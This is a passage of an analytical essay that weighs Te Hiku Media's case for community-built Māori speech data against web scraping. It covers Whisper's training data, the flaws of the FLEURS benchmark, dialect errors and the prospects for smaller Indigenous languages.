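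The station's main reply, made in its licences, is that public tools and data are valuable but most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. It writes that by opening everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". This is persuasive for large-scale training, because a free dataset is worth most to a company that already has the computers and engineers to exploit it. It is less persuasive for a Māori student with a laptop, who could do something useful with ten hours of open recordings and now has to ask first. The station's staff warn that their small team can't respond to every request, and they give priority to Indigenous communities and the people who support them.

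## Why does Mahelona prefer community-built data to web scraping, and does the evidence support him?

Mahelona's case against web scraping, the automatic copying of material from the internet, comes down to four claims:

- Scraping takes people's speech without their permission.
- The profits go elsewhere, and the community ends up buying services in its own language.
- Outsiders can't tell good data in the language from bad.
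- A community can gather enough data itself.

The claim about permission is largely correct, and the station's own work supports the claim about quality well. There is little evidence on profits. The last claim holds for te reo Māori but probably not for most smaller languages.

### Speech taken without asking

Mahelona's main example is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) complained that Whisper got little attention because critics were focused on image generators that copied artists' work. They asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work" from it, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) highlighted in *8th February 2023*. Mahelona calls data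 "the last frontier of colonization" in an article on the 1619 Education website.

He took the question to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user named mmitchell had proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because it had scraped the audio and nobody else had the dataset. Whisper begins each transcript by choosing a language marker, so he suggested setting the probability of the Māori marker to zero as a workaround. The model would then never write Māori, but it would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings. Māori users would lose the service, and nobody would get any data back.

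Mahelona answered that his team wanted OpenAI to disclose which recordings it had used and how it had got them, not to give the team access to the data. OpenAI could meet much of this modest request by publishing a list of websites.

Someone who posts an interview online for learners has agreed to let people watch it, not to let a company train software on it. A defender of scraping might say that people who put captioned videos online expect strangers to use them, and that OpenAI gave Whisper away for free, but neither point establishes consent to training.

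The problem is awkward for Te Hiku Media because OpenAI looked for audio paired with transcripts, which is what the station wants to publish. Part of its answer is Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), its own platform for audio and video. According to NVIDIA, the station built it because the big global platforms require users to sign over certain rights, and about 20 Māori radio stations now use it. A determined person could still scrape whatever is public, but the stations haven't signed over those rights.

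### What were the 1,381 hours?

OpenAI probably trained Whisper on far fewer than the 1,381 hours of te reo Māori that critics often cite. The figure comes from an appendix to OpenAI's own paper, and Chandran (2023) reported it in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the 1,381 hours as translation data, meaning Māori speech paired with English text. Māori is not among the 75 languages it lists with transcription data, in which the speech and text are in the same language.

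Software assigned these labels. One program predicted the language of the audio and another predicted the language of the text. If the languages matched, OpenAI used the pair for transcription. If they differed and the text was English, it used the pair for translation. So if the first program mislabelled an English video as Māori, the video and its English captions went into the dataset as Māori speech with a translation.

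Radford and colleagues had about 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh translation data, more than they had for French or Spanish. When they inspected it, they found that most of it was English audio with English captions.

The Māori figure looks suspicious for the same reason. It is higher than the figure for Swedish (1,055 hours) and higher than Finnish and Danish combined. The same list has 1,614 hours of Latin, which has no native speakers. Perhaps the software had trouble with New Zealand accents, or with English that contained many Māori words.

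Some real Māori speech probably did get into Whisper's training data. The best version of Whisper in the paper had a word error rate of 38.5% on Māori, compared with 95% on Yoruba and 121% on Shona, two other languages with no transcription data. Māori spelling is phonetic, which may explain part of the gap.

The argument about permission applies whether the audio amounts to 100 hours or 1,381. The Welsh mistake also supports Mahelona's claim about outsiders, since any Welsh speaker could have spotted it quickly. But critics should describe the 1,381 hours as audio that OpenAI's software labelled Māori, because nobody outside the company can check how much of it is actually Māori.

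### A better Whisper that the station wouldn't use

Te Hiku Media also fine-tuned Whisper, or trained it further, on Māori and New Zealand English recordings held under its Kaitiakitanga License. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the essay, reports that the word error rate improved significantly. The new version also added punctuation and followed speakers' exact words more closely.

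The summary doesn't give the error rates, but a separate experiment suggests how large such a gain can be. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* describes a small Whisper model fine-tuned on FLEURS, a public set of recordings of sentences read aloud in many languages. Its word error rate on Māori was 30.5%, compared with the 59.5% that Radford and colleagues had measured for the same model without the extra training. The training and test sentences came from the same dataset, so the gain would probably be smaller on other recordings.

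Te Hiku Media said it would not deploy its fine-tuned Whisper because it objected on principle to how OpenAI had obtained the data and thought such models could harm Indigenous languages. If anything, the experiment suggests that scraped audio and community data work well together, and a learner who only wants accurate captions might wish the station had deployed the model.

However, the station had an alternative in its own later recogniser. It has 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the largest Whisper model, so it should be much cheaper to run. It would also have been hard for the station to keep asking other developers to get permission if its own service used a model that OpenAI had trained on scraped audio.

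### Who earns from the language?

Speak AI markets Māori transcription to New Zealand government agencies and Māori-medium schools (*Māori Transcription*). STT.ai also sells it, using models such as Whisper Large V3, with paid plans from $5 (*Whakapānga Whānui ki te Wetereo*). So a Māori school could pay an outside company to run a model that OpenAI probably trained partly on Māori speech.

That falls well short of showing that large profits are leaving the community. The market is small, and neither company's sales pitch is evidence of how many customers it has. Anyone with a suitable computer, including the school, can also run Whisper for free.

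Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, makes a stronger version of the argument, based on control. In Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), he complains that overseas companies scraped the data "with no input from us" and that Māori don't own the output. He worries that technology from outside New Zealand is gaining control over how Māori pass on their knowledge, which could happen even if every product were free.

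### The northern "wh"

The best evidence on quality comes from a problem that Te Hiku Media caused. In 2024 Leoni and colleagues described a speech recogniser that dropped text when the speaker changed during an interview. They built a one-hour test from the station's radio news, which switches between a presenter and interview clips. They then joined recordings of different people to make extra training data, and the model trained with it had a lower word error rate.

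But the station's language specialists read the output and found that the model had got worse at northern speech. Earlier models had spelled words correctly even when northern speakers pronounced "wh" as "h". The new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua* ("dance front"). It also mixed up *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can begin a sentence.

The team was willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either word. But it refused to release one that misspelled the speech of the five iwi the station belongs to, even though the score had improved.

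The team suspected the 930 hours of English it had added so the model could handle both languages. In English, an "h" sound nearly always means the letter "h", as in "happy". Training on more English may have weakened the model's link between a northern speaker's "h" and the spelling "wh".

To restore the balance, the team added about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, with their varied accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic data that mixed Māori and English. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further. Because the team describes the two additions together, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the volunteers' recordings.

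A developer with no one who knew the northern dialect would have seen a better score and released the broken model. Te Hiku Media caught the mistake because it had people who knew the dialect and could stop a release. A large company could hire such people too, but would have less reason to let them overrule a better score for the sake of one regional accent.

### Marking FLEURS like homework

The station's staff have also examined FLEURS, the speech dataset OpenAI used to test Whisper. Its Māori part contains sentences from Wikipedia that professional translators put into Māori and speakers then read aloud. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed this part as they would a student's work.

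They found many beginners' mistakes. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Some short vowels were marked as long. Two of the four speakers had poor pronunciation, and some readings didn't match the sentence on the page. Māori people came up only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

If a test's official transcript misspells a word, a recogniser's correct spelling counts as an error. Whisper's 38.5% error rate on Māori may therefore make it look somewhat worse than it is.

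FLEURS is weak evidence against scraping, though, because it recorded people reading prepared sentences aloud, much as Kōrero Māori did, rather than scraping speech. It is better evidence that outsiders can get a language wrong even when they record its speakers.

Duncan and colleagues built their own test, Te Taumata, mostly from interviews and conversations. The most important part features four native speakers born before 1930.

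| | FLEURS (Māori part) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Kind of speech | Translated Wikipedia sentences, read aloud | Mostly interviews and conversation |

As the station's recogniser improved on the native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as a further sign that FLEURS is unsuitable. The decline may also mean that the recogniser was becoming more specialised. It became slightly less accurate on bilingual speech and on younger people who had grown up speaking Māori, which the team accepted because elders were its priority. That priority makes sense for transcribing an archive, but less sense for voice recognition on phones, which younger people are more likely to want to use.

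The team acknowledges that Te Taumata leans towards the Māori of the far north. The station also keeps it private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a plan for a more independent check, comparing automatic transcripts of the university's archive recordings with human ones.

### What brought the errors down?

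The word error rate of the station's recogniser on Te Taumata fell from 27% to 10%. The first recogniser had a 14% error rate on read sentences, but it could easily have had a 27% error rate on Te Taumata, where people talk over each other and give one-word answers.

Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, Whisper's error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in data. By that rule, the station's 12.5-fold increase would cut its error rate from 27% to about 14%, so the actual result was better than predicted. The rule is only a rough guide, since it comes from comparing different languages in a single model. The station had also replaced DeepSpeech with a newer design called Conformer, which probably helped.

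Volunteers reading sentences can't have supplied most of the 5,000 hours, because the Kōrero Māori collection had only 505 hours in 2022. The station added English and synthetic speech, and its staff also went back to transcribing the archive by hand because they wanted the recogniser to learn from native speakers. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed it. The campaign got the station its first recogniser, but read sentences alone weren't enough for the conversations the station most wanted to transcribe.

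According to NVIDIA's blog post, the recogniser is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for speech that combines Māori and English, so it still makes more than twice as many mistakes when people switch languages, as many Māori speakers do.

Even so, the station's first recogniser is good evidence that a community can gather enough data to be useful. Trained on about 310 hours of audio, it had a word error rate of 14% on read sentences. Four years later, Whisper had an error rate of 38.5% on the read Māori sentences in FLEURS, though it was trained on more than 2,000 times as much audio (680,000 hours across all languages). The gap is large, but the two tests aren't the same, and newer commercial models may do much better than the 2022 version of Whisper.

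### Could a smaller community do it?

Jason Edward Lewis, a researcher at Concordia University in Canada who works on Indigenous approaches to AI, points out that most Indigenous language communities are smaller than the Māori one. About 2,500 people took part in the Kōrero Māori competition, when about 150,000 could hold an everyday conversation in Māori. At the same participation rate, a language with 2,000 speakers would have 33 participants, who would record about four hours at 7.4 minutes each.

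Those 33 people could read for longer, but the recordings would still contain only 33 voices. Their community might also lack a radio station, an archive and a government grant. The Cook Islands researcher who built on Te Hiku Media's Māori data found one way around the shortage, but it requires a larger related language whose community is willing to share its data.

Another option is to start from a large general model. Some newer ones can learn a language from a handful of recordings, which would suit a very small community. But developers first train these models on huge amounts of other people's speech, so the community would have to decide whether it minded where that speech came from.

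Te Hiku Media also relied on outsiders, at least for software. Its first recogniser used Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and the later one used a free toolkit from NVIDIA, so "community-built" describes the data better than the whole system. This doesn't undermine Mahelona's argument about permission, because Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to release their code.

A synthetic voice needs far less data. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (September 2025) announced the first AI voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, made by Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng. They used less than eight hours of good recordings, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), although developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice runs on Piper, free software that works without an internet connection. Keegan and Eng had 68 fluent speakers listen to human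 and synthetic speech.

The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. This isn't comparable with the 10% for Te Hiku Media's recogniser, because a synthetic voice's rate measures how accurately a listener or a transcription program can make out its words. The software also has to imitate only one person, while a recogniser has to transcribe many different speakers. Consent is simpler too, since all the recordings came from a single language expert.

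Keegan had long been thinking about the voice project before dedicated funding let him hire specialists, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). AcademicJobs' *University of Waikato Leads Māori-Led Sovereign AI with Dialect Voice Innovation* reports that the money was an unrestricted grant from Google. If Google was the funder, a big technology company paid for a voice meant to reduce dependence on such companies. That need not compromise the voice, provided that Google has no say over the recordings or the finished model.

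### Getting onto people's phones

Kevin Scannell, an American computer scientist who builds software for Irish and other small languages, raises a different difficulty. People use their languages on phones, and a few large companies decide which languages a phone's keyboard and voice assistant support. Te Hiku Media can offer its own apps, but it can't add te reo Māori to Siri. This matters for Mahelona's aims because he wanted young people to be able to use the language on the devices they already had.

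Commercial products don't always handle Māori well. Open Access' blog post *Getting AI to speak Maori* reports that most synthetic voices fail to pronounce "wh" as an "f" sound. The blogger had to respell "Whaikaha" as "Fye-kar-har", and even this rarely worked properly. STT.ai's Māori-language sales page uses "minu" for minutes instead of the usual *meneti* or *miniti*.

The companies control the phones, but Māori organisations know the language better. In principle, they could cooperate without scraping if a phone maker used the station's Papa Reo interface, and the phone maker would never need to hold the volunteers' recordings. But it would have to accept the station's terms, and it has little commercial reason to do so, because about 190,000 people can converse in Māori and nearly all of them also speak English.
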